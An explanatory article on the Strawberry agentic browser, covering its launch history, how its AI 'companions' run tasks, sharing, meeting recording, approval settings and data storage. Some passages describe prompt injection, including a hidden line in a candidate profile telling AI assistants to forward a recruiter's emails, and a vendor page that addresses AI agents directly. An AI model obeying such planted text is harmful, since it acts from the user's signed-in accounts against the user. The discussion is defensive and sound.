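# The Strawberry AI browser and its launch for non-technical teams

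## What Strawberry is and what it released in October 2026

Strawberry is a web browser for macOS and Windows with built-in AI assistants that can open and read websites, click, type and fill in forms for the user. Its maker, a Stockholm startup also called Strawberry, released version 1.0 on 26 October 2026, taking the browser out of beta, the stage when people can use software that isn't yet considered finished. The company aims the product at people who do not write code, such as sales staff, recruiters, marketers and customer-service teams. They spend much of their day moving information between web pages, inboxes and a CRM (customer relationship management software, where a sales team records its contacts and deals), and few of them can write programs to automate it.

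*Swedish AI browser Strawberry takes on US AI heavy hitters* (Tech.eu, 2026) presented the release as a challenge to the big American AI companies. *Swedish startup Strawberry launches AI browser for non-technical teams* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on the technology site The Next Web, gave a fuller account. Strawberry calls its assistants companions, and according to Stanciuc, the biggest change in version 1.0 is that a team can share them. One salesperson can train a companion to research potential clients, contact them and enter their details in the sales database, and colleagues can then use it without training their own. Companions can also start work at set times or in response to an event, such as an incoming email or a fresh sales lead. If a job is big, for instance research on 200 companies, a companion can split it among sub-agents that work simultaneously. The browser can record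 Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet meetings from the user's own computer, without a bot joining the call, and turn them into notes and follow-up tasks. The company says a companion stops for the user's approval before it sends an email or changes a record.

The dated update log on Strawberry's website does not match this list. Its summary of version 1.0 mentions only a new look for companions, which users design themselves, and a "plaza" where the companions gather between jobs. The log gives earlier dates for the features in the press report: 17 November 2025 for companion sharing, 15 March 2026 for scheduled and event-triggered work, and 26 May 2026 for sub-agents and meeting recording. An older copy of Strawberry's *What's new* dates the sub-agent update to 17 July instead, still three months before 1.0. The entries for 8 and 21 October 2026 list more new functions than the 1.0 entry,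 including one-off tasks, a WhatsApp connection and meeting transcripts that identify the speaker.

So with version 1.0, the company seems mostly to have declared that features beta users had already had for months were ready for work. Stanciuc's emphasis on sharing may still be fair, because a companion shared in November 2025 probably had less to pass on. Strawberry did not announce memory that lasts between sessions until February 2026.

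### How a browser agent works

A companion is a browser agent, an AI system that does tasks by opening, reading, clicking and typing in web pages. The programmer Simon Willison defines agents as "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal" in *111 posts tagged “ai-agents”*, a blog index page. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. A tool is an action the surrounding software performs when the model's output calls for it. In a browser, these are mostly the actions a person performs with a mouse and keyboard.

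Strawberry's *canonical facts for AI agents*, a web page the company wrote for language models to read, gives the example of finding 20 companies that have just raised a seed round (a startup's first substantial investment) and putting them in a sheet. The browser gives the model the request and the content of the open page. The model chooses one action, such as opening a site that reports on startup funding, and the browser performs it. The browser then sends the new page to the model, which checks whether the action worked. A list of funding rounds may have loaded, a cookie notice may be covering it, or the site may require a login. The model chooses the next action based on what it finds, and the cycle repeats until the sheet has 20 rows or the agent stops for help. Mistakes that the check misses can affect later steps. If the agent mistakes a company's second round for its first, the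 wrong row goes into the sheet, and any email it later drafts from that row is wrong too.

In older automation, a programmer chose the steps. The people behind Strawberry used to publish a toolkit for that kind of work, called Dendrite. Its sample script for sending an email through Outlook goes to the mailbox, confirms that the page is "An email inbox", clicks "The new email button", fills in the recipient, subject and message, and sends the email. An AI model helped find the part of the page that matched each description, but a programmer had written down every step in order. With a browser agent, the user states the result and the model works out the steps. A recruiter who cannot code can therefore automate tasks this way, but nobody has read through the steps before they happen.

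Most office work sits behind a login, so an agent that could see only public pages would be of little use in sales or recruiting. When someone logs in to a website, the site stores a small file, called a cookie, in the browser. The browser sends the cookie with every later request, and the site treats those requests as coming from that person. This is called a signed-in session. The Dendrite toolkit let scripts reuse such a session. One command opened a browser window, the programmer logged in by hand, and the toolkit saved the cookies. A script could then send mail or download the month's bank transactions without another login.

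Strawberry's companion works in the browser where the user has already logged in, so there is nothing to copy. Charles Maddock, the company's chief executive, calls this the core insight behind the product. In an interview for *Seeding the Future with Strawberry* (2025), an article by the Strawberry investor General Catalyst, he argued that agents can start "without any annoying setup" when the user's accounts are already open. General Catalyst also saw an advantage in users not having to give their logins to an outside agent. However, websites will generally record the companion's actions as the user's own.

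A chatbot returns text in a window, and the user copies it to wherever it belongs. It can draft a CRM entry but can't update the CRM unless someone has connected the two. Strawberry is more like a browser extension, which is an add-on to another company's browser, such as Google's Chrome. Some extensions can also read pages and click in them, within the limits that the browser's maker sets. Strawberry describes the extension as a panel on top of someone else's product, whereas its own companions operate the browser itself. That gives the company more control over tabs, permissions and pauses, but customers have to change browsers.

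Giving an agent a signed-in session exposes it to prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats text placed in a page, email or file as an instruction. The model receives both the user's request and the page's content as text, and it has no certain way to distinguish the user's instructions from the rest. For example, a candidate's profile might contain a line, hidden in white letters on a white background, telling AI assistants to forward the recruiter's latest emails to some address. If the recruiter's companion read the profile and obeyed the line, it would send the emails from the recruiter's own account. Strawberry's *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists suspected prompt-injection attacks among the incidents for which the company processes personal data, and its rules of use require customers to promptly report any they suspect.

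The page of canonical facts is a harmless relative of the same thing. On it, the company addresses AI agents directly, tells them what to call the product and what not to call it, and names Strawberry as the best agentic browser. The company labels the page openly and doesn't use it to attack anyone. Still, an assistant that followed those directions while comparing browsers for a customer would be taking instructions from a vendor.

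### From programmers' toolkit to office browser

The company began as Dendrite, and its legal name is still Dendrite Systems, Inc. Strawberry's *Data Processing Agreement* (2026), the contract that governs customers' personal data, lists it as doing business as Strawberry, with an address in San Francisco. Its Swedish arm, Strawberry Browser AB, used to be called Dendrite Systems AB. The press's label "Swedish startup" therefore describes the team better than the parent company. EQT's *Strawberry*, a portfolio page from another of its investors, lists the country as "US/Sweden". Strawberry announced on an older version of its about page that the team planned to move to San Francisco in 2025, but on the current version it still places the team in Stockholm, next to a photograph of ten people.

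Sources give different founding years for Strawberry, but the work much more likely began in 2024 than in 2020. AI World's *Strawberry raises $6M to bring AI automation into the browser* (2025) says that Maddock, Arian Hanifi and Sebastian Thunman founded the company "last year", meaning 2024, while Startups.fm's directory entry, *Strawberry*, gives 2020. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 2 February 2024 as the creation date of Dendrite's code repository. By the company's own account, Maddock turned to building AI agents full-time when GPT-3.5 came out, and OpenAI did not release that model until 2022. A company-register entry would settle the date of incorporation.

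All three founders are programmers. Maddock, whom the older about page calls the original founder, had built several startups and a multiplayer game called Fishards. Hanifi has degrees in computer science and in business and economics, and Thunman dropped out of high school to start a first company. The last version of their toolkit, 0.2.8, came out on 8 January 2025. According to a notice now on its download page, active development has ended and the code remains free to study and adapt.

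Strawberry appeared publicly on 22 April 2025 as a "pre-beta" on Product Hunt, a website where makers present new products and visitors vote on them. The founders wrote there that they were fans of Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, but when they shared their excitement with non-technical friends, they realised that the AI revolution "had not yet meaningfully touched their lives". They reasoned that the browser is to an office worker what the code editor is to a programmer, so they would build "the Cursor for the web". They added on the older version of their about page, but not on the current one, that many of these friends feared losing their jobs to automation because they could not compete.

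The company had spent the previous year making tools for people who write code. Chris Messina, who introduced Strawberry to Product Hunt, pointed out its connection to Dendrite in the comments, and the team thanked Messina for recognising "our previous product". Both products exist to get AI through a login and into a working account, but Strawberry can take instructions from people who don't write code.

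The team was made up of four developers at the time. They let Product Hunt users skip the waiting list for a day, and the launch became the site's Product of the Day and then Product of the Week, according to General Catalyst. Some early testers had trouble logging in to websites, which Strawberry's agents need because they work through signed-in sessions. One could not log in to Google on a Mac because passkeys (credentials stored on a device in place of a password) did not work. The company's log dates built-in passkey support to 14 January 2026. Support for Chrome extensions, which the team expected "in the coming months", came with the sub-agent update later that year.

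*AI browser Strawberry raises $6m from General Catalyst and Lovable founder* (Nicol-Schwarz, 2025) reported on 14 October 2025 that the company had raised $6 million and was releasing a beta. General Catalyst and EQT Ventures led the round, and founders of the software companies Lovable, Supabase and Hugging Face joined it. EQT Ventures' partners told Silicon Canals that they knew Maddock before the company existed and had become its first investor. Tech.eu's *Strawberry raises $6M to make advanced AI automation intuitive* reported that the money would go towards more engineering and design. The sum was modest for that year; Nicol-Schwarz compared it with $200 million for Lovable, also from Stockholm, and $180 million for the automation company n8n. The same article placed Strawberry among startups that build tools around other companies' models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so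 what a companion can do depends partly on suppliers that Strawberry does not control.

The beta had room for 10,000 users, according to the launch notice on Product Hunt's *Strawberry* page. The company opened the beta to the public on 17 February 2026, about ten months after the first launch. Hyperight's *Stockholm-Based AI Browser Strawberry Moves to Open Beta to Automate Web Workflows* rounded this up to a year of closed testing. With the open beta, Strawberry introduced a new sign-up process in which an agent, if the user agrees, looks them up on the web and builds a profile that it uses to suggest tasks. The company also said users could "hand off real work and trust that it gets done", but a launch note is weak evidence of reliability.

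In April 2025 the founders wanted to put AI "into the hands of the average person", but in its privacy policy of 14 June 2026 the company offers the service only to businesses, for business use, and expressly excludes consumers. Anyone can still download the browser for free, but under the company's terms a person who signs up does so on behalf of a business. Strawberry released version 1.0 in October 2026, and another update on 16 November let team members pay for chats through their own ChatGPT subscriptions.

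### "AI browser" or "agentic browser"

Stanciuc and Tech.eu both use "AI browser" in their headlines. On its page of canonical facts, Strawberry calls the term "off-brand and imprecise" and asks for "agentic browser" instead. It argues that an AI browser helps a person who is browsing, with summaries, chat and writing help, while an agentic browser does the browsing itself. The distinction has some merit, and buyers ought to know which kind they are getting, because software that can only summarise a form cannot submit it by mistake.

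Common usage has not followed, though, and the company hasn't been consistent either. Nicol-Schwarz used both terms in the same article. On Product Hunt, the founders titled their first launch "AI browser that saves you 18h/week", and they later adopted the slogan "the self-driving browser". In the site's October 2025 launch thread, Thunman told a user that Strawberry was "less of an agentic browser and more of an agent building platform". "AI browser" remains the handier name for any web browser with a built-in AI assistant that can read pages and, in some products, including Strawberry, operate them.

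## How companions carry out a job

Strawberry's user documentation explains in some detail how the company designed companions to operate pages and apps, but it is poor evidence of how well they do so. Parts of the documentation also predate the finished product, including the help page on companions, which Strawberry revised on 24 September 2026, a month before version 1.0.

Strawberry's *Agent runs* distinguishes agent runs from conversation. If a user asks what a long email means, the companion replies in chat. In an agent run, the companion does multi-step work and may search the web, open tabs, use connected apps, create files, run code, ask the user a question or start sub-agents.

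### The parts of a companion

A companion is, in practice, a folder of saved text and files plus a choice of AI model. The folder starts with instructions, in which a sales manager might write that the companion works for a payroll-software firm, writes to Swedish customers in Swedish and never offers a discount. Strawberry suggests keeping one companion for closely related work and creating others when a job needs different instructions, memories or routines.

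Memory holds facts and preferences. Strawberry recommends saving information that will stay true for a while, such as the user's role, the company's products, a preferred writing style and the ideal customer profile (ICP), which describes the kind of company a sales team most wants to sell to. It advises against saving passwords, one-off tasks or anything that will soon be out of date. A user's companions all share some memory, and each can also have its own, so a recruiting companion need not hold the sales companion's notes. Users can ask a companion what it remembers and tell it to correct mistakes.

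A skill holds a process, such as "Check the company's own website first, and leave the cell blank if two sources disagree," while a fact such as "We sell to companies with 50 to 500 employees" belongs in memory. The sample skill in Strawberry's *Skills* is for studying a competitor. The companion asks which competitor the user means and what decision depends on the answer. It reads the competitor's official pages, notes its prices, target customers and main claims, and compares them with the user's own company. It then writes a short brief with source links and notes on confidence. The sample ends with an instruction to ask before sending messages, signing up for products or using paid tools.

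After a chat that went well, users can type "Create a skill for me from this workflow", and the companion drafts a skill for them to review. This suits Strawberry's intended customers, many of whom know their job thoroughly but have never had to write it down as a procedure.

Each companion also has its own files, such as a price list or an email template. Strawberry introduced these file systems in February 2026, partly to stop companions losing track during long jobs. In April, it let companions work in ordinary folders on the user's computer.

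A routine makes a companion start work without a new request. Strawberry's *Put the recurring work on a schedule* describes a routine as a trigger, a set of instructions and a companion to run them. The trigger can be a time of day, an interval, a single date or an event in a connected app, such as a new email. Strawberry also accepts cron expressions, a compact notation that programmers use for schedules like "every weekday at seven".

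Routines run only while Strawberry is open on the user's computer, and any that come due while it is closed wait until it reopens. Strawberry advertises a review that is "waiting when you sit down on Monday", but this requires leaving the computer awake and the browser open all weekend. If the user shuts their laptop on Friday, the review doesn't start until Monday morning. Likewise, if a customer writes at eleven at night while the browser is closed, Strawberry doesn't draft a reply until somebody opens it.

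Strawberry's companions run on models made by other companies. In February 2026 Strawberry made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the default and added an automatic switch to a backup if the supplier's service went down. By November, customers on paid plans could choose among models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and others, according to Strawberry. Two models can carry out the same skill differently, so a team that has tested a process should probably test it again after the model changes.

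### What "training" a companion means

Stanciuc described users training companions, and reported that the company says companions learn over time how a team works. Training a companion means saving instructions, facts and procedures, which the software can give to the model along with a later request. In AI research, training normally means adjusting a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, but nothing in Strawberry's account of companions requires that.

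Strawberry's *Business Terms of Service* (2026) also suggests that a companion's lessons are not stored in the model's weights. In it, the company promises not to use customers' content to train its own or anyone else's generative AI models unless the customer agrees in writing. The choice of models is further evidence, since lessons stored in Claude's weights would be lost when a user switched to GPT. Strawberry does allow itself to use de-identified or aggregated data derived from customers' work for product development.

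This arrangement lets the user read much of what a companion has "learned" and delete whatever is wrong. But a skill is only text, which the model interprets afresh every time, so a companion, unlike a Dendrite script, can skip or misread a step.

A companion doesn't improve through repetition alone. If it confuses two companies with similar names, it may well do so again on the next run unless the correction is saved in its memory or the skill. Saved text also goes out of date. Strawberry tells users to review it when their product or target customers change, when a companion keeps repeating outdated assumptions, or when a routine starts producing "noisy results".

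### Three ways to reach an app

A companion can reach a service through a built-in integration, through an app connection that the user authorises, or through the website itself.

A built-in integration has a fixed set of operations, such as reading a customer record or drafting a reply. In August 2026, Strawberry counted 93 integrations, including Gmail, Google Sheets, Notion and Stripe. Together they had 1,257 hand-written operations, or about 13.5 each. To connect an app, the user typically signs in on the service's own page and agrees to give Strawberry access. This procedure, called OAuth, lets the user connect the app without giving Strawberry the password. For some services, Strawberry asks for a key or token instead.

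Another 1,975 apps connect through an account the user authorises. With the 93, that makes 2,068, which is presumably the basis for the "over 2,000 connected apps" that Strawberry advertises. The total doesn't show what Strawberry can do in each app. The company counts operations only for the 93, and a connection that can read contacts but can't create them doesn't help with data entry. A buyer would learn more by checking the two or three apps the team depends on.

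For everything else, the companion works in the user's signed-in session and uses the website as the user would. Strawberry names LinkedIn and X as sites it reaches this way. If a site requires a password or a one-time code, the user enters it in the page and the companion continues from there. Strawberry states that an agent should not ask for such codes in chat.

An integration is usually a better choice than working through a web page if it has the right operation. A request to create a contact has defined fields for the name and email address. On a web page, the companion has to find the right boxes, and it can put the phone number in the wrong one or fail to find what it needs after the site changes its layout. Strawberry recommends a connector when the supported operations are the safer route. But an integration can do only what its developers included, and there are many office tasks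 they didn't anticipate.

Companies can also link Strawberry to their internal systems through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way of connecting AI software to tools. Users add a connection by entering either a server's address or a command to run on their own computer. Setting up the command, at least, requires technical knowledge.

Strawberry shares its built-in app connections across all browser profiles signed in to the same Strawberry account. If a freelance recruiter keeps a separate profile for each of two clients, website logins and browsing history stay separate, but companions in both profiles can use the same connected Gmail and CRM accounts. The recruiter therefore has to check which account a task will use.

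### Researching 200 companies

The documentation gives enough detail to work out how Stanciuc's example of the 200 companies should go. Suppose a firm sells payroll software to companies with 50 to 500 employees. One of its salespeople returns from a trade fair with a spreadsheet of 200 company names. The salesperson wants to know how big each company is, who runs its finance department and whether it is hiring, and wants the good prospects added to Attio, the firm's CRM.

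The salesperson attaches the spreadsheet and asks for a plan. Strawberry's *Plans and todos* explains that each chat has one plan, which the companion keeps in a file called PLAN.md and the browser displays in the chat. The file can contain notes and a list of tasks, each with a title, a description and a state, such as pending, in progress or completed. One task might have the title "Find the head of finance" and the description "Record the person's name and job title, and link to the page where you found them".

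The companion doesn't wait for approval of its plan unless the user asks it to. Strawberry suggests the wording "Do not start execution until I approve it." The pause is worth having for a job that covers 200 companies. If the plan counts employees across a whole corporate group, for example, a 60-person subsidiary of a multinational will look far too big for the firm's product. The salesperson can correct that with one sentence before the companion starts.

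The companion then divides the list, perhaps among ten sub-agents with 20 companies each. They work at the same time, and each can keep its own plan file. Strawberry's own example, a market research job, divides the work by subject instead, with separate sub-agents for competitors, pricing, customer reviews and checking sources. Dividing by company seems more natural for a long list, but each sub-agent may then define "hiring" slightly differently. The plan should define the term for all of them, for instance as at least one job advertisement in the past 30 days.

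For each company, a sub-agent might search for the official website, read the "About us" page, look for the finance chief on LinkedIn through the salesperson's signed-in session and check the careers page. If two companies have the same name, the companion can ask the salesperson which one was at the fair. If something interrupts a sub-agent, a banner can offer to reopen or resume its work. Strawberry advises users to review the context first, especially when the task involved an outside app. Otherwise, a sub-agent that stopped halfway through adding contacts could add some of them twice.

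During or after the job, the salesperson can open the work trace, a record of what the companion and its sub-agents did. The trace can include searches, browser actions, file changes, app operations and questions to the user. If the finished spreadsheet lists a small bakery with 4,000 employees, the trace should help the salesperson find the page the number came from.

Plausible mistakes are harder to find. If the companion got 95% of the rows right, ten of the 200 would be wrong. A finance chief who left last year looks the same in a spreadsheet as one who still works there. Strawberry suggests asking for source links and confidence levels when research quality matters. With links in the sheet, the salesperson can check 20 random rows in a few minutes. The confidence levels are the companion's own estimates, so they are more useful for deciding which rows to check first than which to skip.

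If 70 companies fit, the companion can enter them in Attio through the built-in integration, pausing wherever the approval settings require it. After some app actions, Strawberry shows a "Go to" button that opens the new or changed item. Some of the 70 may already be in the CRM under slightly different names, so the salesperson also needs to tell the companion how to match them, preferably by web address rather than company name.

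If the result is good, the salesperson asks the companion to save the method as a skill. The draft should include the definition of hiring, the order of the sources, the matching rule and when the companion must ask. Strawberry suggests adding a step in which the companion asks for a sample size before it runs the full workflow. A trial on ten companies would expose most misunderstandings and cost far less than a run on 200. The firm's preferred customer size goes into memory because many tasks need it.

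The last step is to schedule the job to repeat. The trade-fair list is finished, so the weekly version needs a fresh source, such as companies that have just advertised for a payroll clerk and aren't yet in Attio. The salesperson types "Do this workflow every Tuesday morning", and the companion asks for missing details, such as which account to use, what warrants a notification and what must wait for approval. A routine can point to a saved skill, and it then follows the latest version of that skill each time it runs.

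Each run opens its own chat, and Strawberry records what the run did and what it cost. If a run finds nothing significant, Strawberry can delete the chat automatically. This keeps the chat list short, but the salesperson may not be able to tell whether a companion found nothing because there was no news that week or because a job site changed its layout. After two or three Tuesdays without results, the salesperson should check the run history.

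### Recruitment, customer support and marketing

Other departments use the same parts, but their jobs start differently and carry different risks. Strawberry describes recruiters using companions to find candidates, prepare interviews and update the applicant tracking system (ATS), the recruiter's equivalent of a CRM. The steps resemble the sales example, except that the companion researches people instead of companies. A wrong row matters more here because someone can lose an interview over it. Strawberry's business terms require a qualified professional to review advice, decisions or recommendations about employment before the customer relies on them, so a recruiter has to check any shortlist a companion suggests.

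Support work usually starts with an event. In an example from Strawberry, a companion reads new support conversations, finds each customer's account, drafts a response and flags for review any customer who may not renew. The companion handles one customer at a time, so sub-agents matter less and speed matters more. A routine that runs only while somebody's browser is open limits this kind of work, particularly outside office hours.

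Marketing jobs, such as comparing competitors or tracking what people write about a brand on social media, are mostly reading. They typically end in a report, so a mistake stays in the report until a person acts on it. That makes them a sensible place to start, and Strawberry advises customers to begin with "read-heavy workflows" before they let companions change anything.

### Sharing a companion with colleagues

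Maddock told Stanciuc that a person who is good with Claude today "keeps all of it on their own laptop". The company's answer is to let users share a companion with one other Strawberry user, chosen team members or a whole team. Teammates can use a companion shared directly by email immediately, while someone outside the team may have to accept it first.

A colleague who receives a shared companion gets access to its synced folder, which Strawberry says includes its instructions, memories, "observations" and companion-specific skills. The company also warns users to review sharing before they put sensitive files in the folder, which implies that those files are shared too. Chat history is not shared, so each colleague starts a new chat.

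Colleagues who share a companion can't read a user's private chats with it, but they can read its memory, which may contain information from those chats. For example, if a sales manager mentions in a private chat that a customer is about to leave, the companion might save this to its memory as useful context. Anyone about to share a companion should therefore read through its memory first.

App connections belong to a user's Strawberry account, and the company does not list them among the things a colleague receives with a shared companion. The companion would presumably use the colleague's own Gmail and CRM logins. If so, it can't do the job until the colleague has connected the same apps, and it may find different records if the colleague has narrower CRM access.

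It is less clear whether routines are shared. Strawberry doesn't list them among the things a share includes, but it promises teams "shared routines" on its page about meetings. A team that relies on a weekly routine needs to know whose computer it runs on, because it stops when that person closes the browser, for example to go on holiday.

As of late September 2026, anyone who received a shared companion could edit its settings, memories and skills until the owner stopped sharing it. Strawberry says that when one person improves a companion, "everyone gets the better version."

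Changes that make a shared companion worse also reach everyone who uses it. At the payroll firm, a new employee who sells only to restaurants might tell the companion to ignore companies with fewer than 100 employees. The companion could save that as a general rule, and the next Tuesday routine would skip half of the firm's market without producing an error. Colleagues would see a shorter list and might blame a slow week. A freelancer or agency outside the team gets the same edit access.

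Teams can make one person responsible for each shared companion, keep dated copies of important skills elsewhere, and leave personal preferences out of shared memory. A small group that talks every day will probably need fewer of these precautions. In a sales department of 50, though, edit access for everyone is a strong reason to share a companion with a few chosen members first. Files that people only need to consult can go in the team workspace, a shared folder that companions can use as context.

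### Recording meetings

Strawberry captures the user's voice through the microphone and everyone else's from the computer's sound output, so no bot has to join the call. On a Mac, it needs permission for the microphone and for screen and system audio, followed by a restart. On Windows, there is no separate request for system audio. For in-person meetings, Strawberry uses only the microphone.

Strawberry offers to record a meeting when it detects the link to a supported video call, and it can send a reminder before a meeting in Google Calendar. The user can also start recording by pressing a "Start meeting" button. A small floating control then shows the sound level and lets the user pause or stop. No bot appears in the list of attendees, so the other participants may not know about the recording unless the user tells them, and the law may require their consent.

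Afterwards, Strawberry produces a transcript and a summary with decisions, action items and the people involved. After a sales call, a companion can then draft the follow-up email, update the customer's CRM record and propose a time for the next meeting. If the sequence works well, the user can save it as a skill. Past transcripts remain searchable, so a salesperson can ask what a customer said about pricing in March.

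Transcription accuracy depends partly on the equipment. Strawberry's *Transcription troubleshooting* suggests using the built-in microphone if a Bluetooth headset gives poor results, and adding names and jargon the software is likely to mishear. These fixes are worth making before a companion starts writing to the CRM, because colleagues will take a misheard product name in a customer record as fact.

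Strawberry is inconsistent about where meeting audio goes. Its meetings page says the transcript "stays on your device", but its troubleshooting advice says transcription requires internet access and explains what to do when the browser can't reach the "transcription servers". The computer probably records the sound and sends it to a server, which returns the text. Even then, the claim about the transcript is hard to reconcile with the shared transcripts that Strawberry offers teams on the same page. Strawberry records without adding a bot to the call, but a company that handles confidential conversations can't safely assume that the audio stays on the device.

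## What companions may do without asking, and where the data goes

On its page of canonical facts, Strawberry tells AI systems not to describe the product as acting unsupervised, because "Important steps always wait for the user's approval." Its examples of important steps are sending email, making payments and anything destructive. The company is more careful in its user documentation, where it explains that permission settings determine which "supported actions" require approval, and that saved permissions can let an action go ahead without a new prompt. So a companion can send an email without asking if the user has already told it not to ask.

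The company's list of important steps varies too. The examples Stanciuc reported at the launch also included publishing posts and changing records. In its business terms of 14 June 2026, Strawberry listed fewer actions that prompt for approval and named others for which it was still working to add prompts.

| Action | Public statements (canonical facts and launch report) | Business terms, June 2026 |
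|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Asks first | Asks first |
| Deleting files or accounts | Asks first | Asks first in most cases |
| Making a payment | Asks first | Planned |
| Publishing a post | Asks first | Not listed |
| Changing a record | Asks first | Not listed |
| Submitting a form on an outside website | Not mentioned | Planned |

The list in the terms may be incomplete, and it is four months older than version 1.0, so the company may have added payments and record changes since. The help page on permissions, which Strawberry revised on 24 September, describes the normal mode only as "standard permission rules for each action type" and doesn't give the rules.

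### The controls

Users choose between two permission modes. Default applies the standard rules. In Ask Always, the companion asks before any action that has an approval control, unless the user has already saved a permission for it. For example, if a salesperson saved a permission for sending Gmail messages and later switched to Ask Always, the companion could still send them without asking. To stop this, the salesperson has to change the saved permission in the Permanent Permissions list and then check existing chats for approvals.

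Some actions have no approval control, so a companion can take them without asking in either mode. Strawberry gives some app reads as an example. A companion with access to Gmail may therefore be able to search years of email without asking.

For each connected app, the user may find a list of actions, each of which can be set to "Ask every time", "Always allow" or "Disable action". The lists differ between apps, and some actions aren't on them. Disabling an action is the strictest choice because it leaves no prompt for a hurried user to click through. A support team that never wants a companion to delete customer records can disable deletion if the app's page lists it. The documentation doesn't cover whether this also stops the companion from opening the same service in a tab and pressing "Delete" there.

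A permanent permission applies in every chat, while a chat-specific one applies only in the chat where the user gave it. A chat-specific permission stays in place after the user closes the chat's tab or the companion finishes, so someone who returns to an old chat may be working under permissions they have forgotten.

Access to folders on the computer has its own controls, and the company advises granting access only to the folders a task needs. Companions can also ask to run commands on the computer. Since the update of 16 November 2026, the request explains in plain words what the command would do, and "Always allow" shows exactly what it covers. For a longer script, it covers only that same script. These changes are an improvement for people who can't read code. The update also gave Mac users a switch called "Full host access", which lets a companion work outside its sandbox, the closed-off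 area that normally limits its access. The companion then has the same access to files and the network as the user, and the switch stays on until the user turns it off.

### One email under two settings

The salesperson at the payroll firm asks a companion to write to a finance chief from the trade fair and suggest a meeting. The companion reads their earlier emails in Gmail and the contact's record in Attio, probably without asking permission. It passes what it needs to the AI model, which writes a draft. These steps are the same whichever setting the salesperson has chosen for sending.

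With "Ask every time", an approval card shows the email's recipients, subject and body before the companion sends it. The salesperson can edit all three, and the text already includes the Gmail signature, so the card should closely match what the customer will receive. If the companion has chosen someone with the same name at another company or offered a discount, the salesperson can correct that before approving the email. The card helps less with plausible errors. If the email says the customer has 300 employees and the real number is 130, the salesperson has to know that or look it up.

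With "Always allow", the companion writes the same draft and sends it. The salesperson can read it in the work trace or Gmail's sent folder, but only after it has gone to the customer. In March 2026, Strawberry added a partial safeguard to the beta, an eight-second countdown before sensitive actions in apps where the user had switched off asking. The company called this "plenty of time to hit cancel if something looks off". Eight seconds is enough to notice the wrong name at the top, but most people need more than half a minute to read a 200-word email. The September help page on permissions doesn't mention the countdown, so version 1.0 may not have it.

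Strawberry's rules seem to forbid using "Always allow" for email. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) requires customers to "enable and use" any approval steps the product offers, and the business terms repeat this requirement specifically for sending messages. If a customer turns on a mode that bypasses approvals, the terms make the customer solely responsible for what the companion does in that mode. A sales manager who lets the team choose "Always allow" may not be aware of these terms.

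The terms also make customers responsible for using company-wide controls, "where available", to require approvals across their organisation. The help page on permissions describes only settings that each user changes. An employer should ask whether an administrator can lock these settings.

### When nobody is at the computer

A routine can run unattended, but the browser must be open. Strawberry's sub-agent update added a "Stay Awake" function that keeps a Mac from sleeping while a companion works on a longer task.

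Strawberry says on its canonical facts page that a run needing approval "pauses and waits", even if the app restarts. If that applies to routines, an email set to "Ask every time" that came up at three in the morning would wait until someone arrived to approve it. Strawberry doesn't say in its documentation on routines whether such a request expires or whether later runs wait behind it. An hourly routine could perhaps build up many approval cards over a weekend, some of them for replies that a colleague has already sent.

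With a permanent permission, the email should go out, because these permissions apply in every chat and each run of a routine opens a new chat. A countdown would not protect a user who is asleep. Chat-specific approvals presumably don't carry over to the new chat. The company also tells users to review "Routine permissions" but doesn't explain what those are, so routines may have further rules.

Strawberry's *Routine best practices* suggests writing the approval step into the routine's instructions: "Draft the reply and notify me. Do not send until I approve." The model has to interpret this correctly on every run, and text planted in an incoming email might cause it to send without approval. The app's "Ask every time" setting should be more dependable because the software around the model shows the approval card, but a careful user would use both.

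### Clicks on ordinary web pages

The documentation describes approval cards for actions in connected apps. It is much less clear what happens when a companion works through a website in the user's signed-in session, as it does on LinkedIn. Asking before every click would be impractical, since a search through 200 company websites might need thousands of clicks. But "Send", "Publish" and "Place order" are also buttons on a page, and the browser has to distinguish them from routine clicks.

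The June terms suggest that it didn't always do so. Approvals for some actions, including external form submissions and payments, were still to come. The terms do list a prompt before a new agent session starts, so the user may have approved the whole job without approving each step. In its data processing agreement, Strawberry promises "permission gates for high-impact Actions" but doesn't define high impact or say whether the gates cover web pages.

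Users can instead watch a companion work. Since November, the page where it is working glows in the companion's colour, and the work trace can include browser actions. Watching works well enough for a short task in one tab but badly for ten sub-agents, and the trace records clicks only after they happen.

The documents don't specify whether a companion asks before it sends a LinkedIn message or submits a job application form. A buyer could find out in ten minutes by having a companion send a harmless message to a colleague through a website that isn't connected as an app, and then submit a test form. The companion's behavior may differ between sites.

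### What Strawberry stores, and where

According to the page of canonical facts, passwords, browsing history and cookies stay on the user's device. Strawberry says it keeps passwords in the operating system's own store, such as Keychain on a Mac, and cannot read them in plain text.

For connected apps such as Gmail, though, Strawberry holds a token that gives it access without the password. It stores these tokens encrypted in a cloud database and doesn't share the encryption keys with AI providers. So even if the statement about passwords is accurate, the company still has what it needs to open a customer's mailbox.

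Strawberry's privacy policy says the browser relies on the operating system to protect data stored on the device and adds no encryption of its own. This data can include chat history and logs of what a companion exchanged with websites during its tasks. Companies should therefore make sure that disk encryption is on before they install Strawberry on staff laptops.

Chats used to stay mostly on the device as well. Strawberry wrote on an older security page that "important information will not end up on our servers", although larger chats and uploaded files were stored with the cloud company Cloudflare for seven days. Since August 2026, chats have synced between a user's computers. Strawberry now encrypts messages and drafts before saving them on its servers, but stores chat titles and "lightweight metadata" separately. A title like "Replace our finance director" reveals a lot by itself. Strawberry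 doesn't say who holds the encryption key, so customers can't assume that the company is unable to read the encrypted messages and drafts.

According to the privacy policy, the company is continuing to move more kinds of data to the cloud. After a contract ends, it deletes the customer's content within 90 days by default, though copies can remain in backups for up to 90 more days. The documents also describe a feature called Activity Memory, which takes periodic screenshots, including of programs outside the browser. It is off by default and may not be available to everyone.

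Bug reports and public links can share more than users intend. Strawberry automatically attaches logs to a bug report and, where the options are available, preselects the current chat and a screenshot of the tab. A recruiter who reports a bug with a candidate's profile open may want to untick both. A public link to a file lets anyone who has it read that copy until the user revokes the link.

Stanciuc reported that companies can keep customer data within the EU. The June privacy policy promises to process the data of users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) within that area only "where feasible", and says the company processes data in both the EU and the United States. Strawberry may have introduced a stricter option for version 1.0. A customer who needs that guarantee should get it in the contract and ask whether it covers the AI providers too,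 because a file stored in Europe can still be processed by a model elsewhere.

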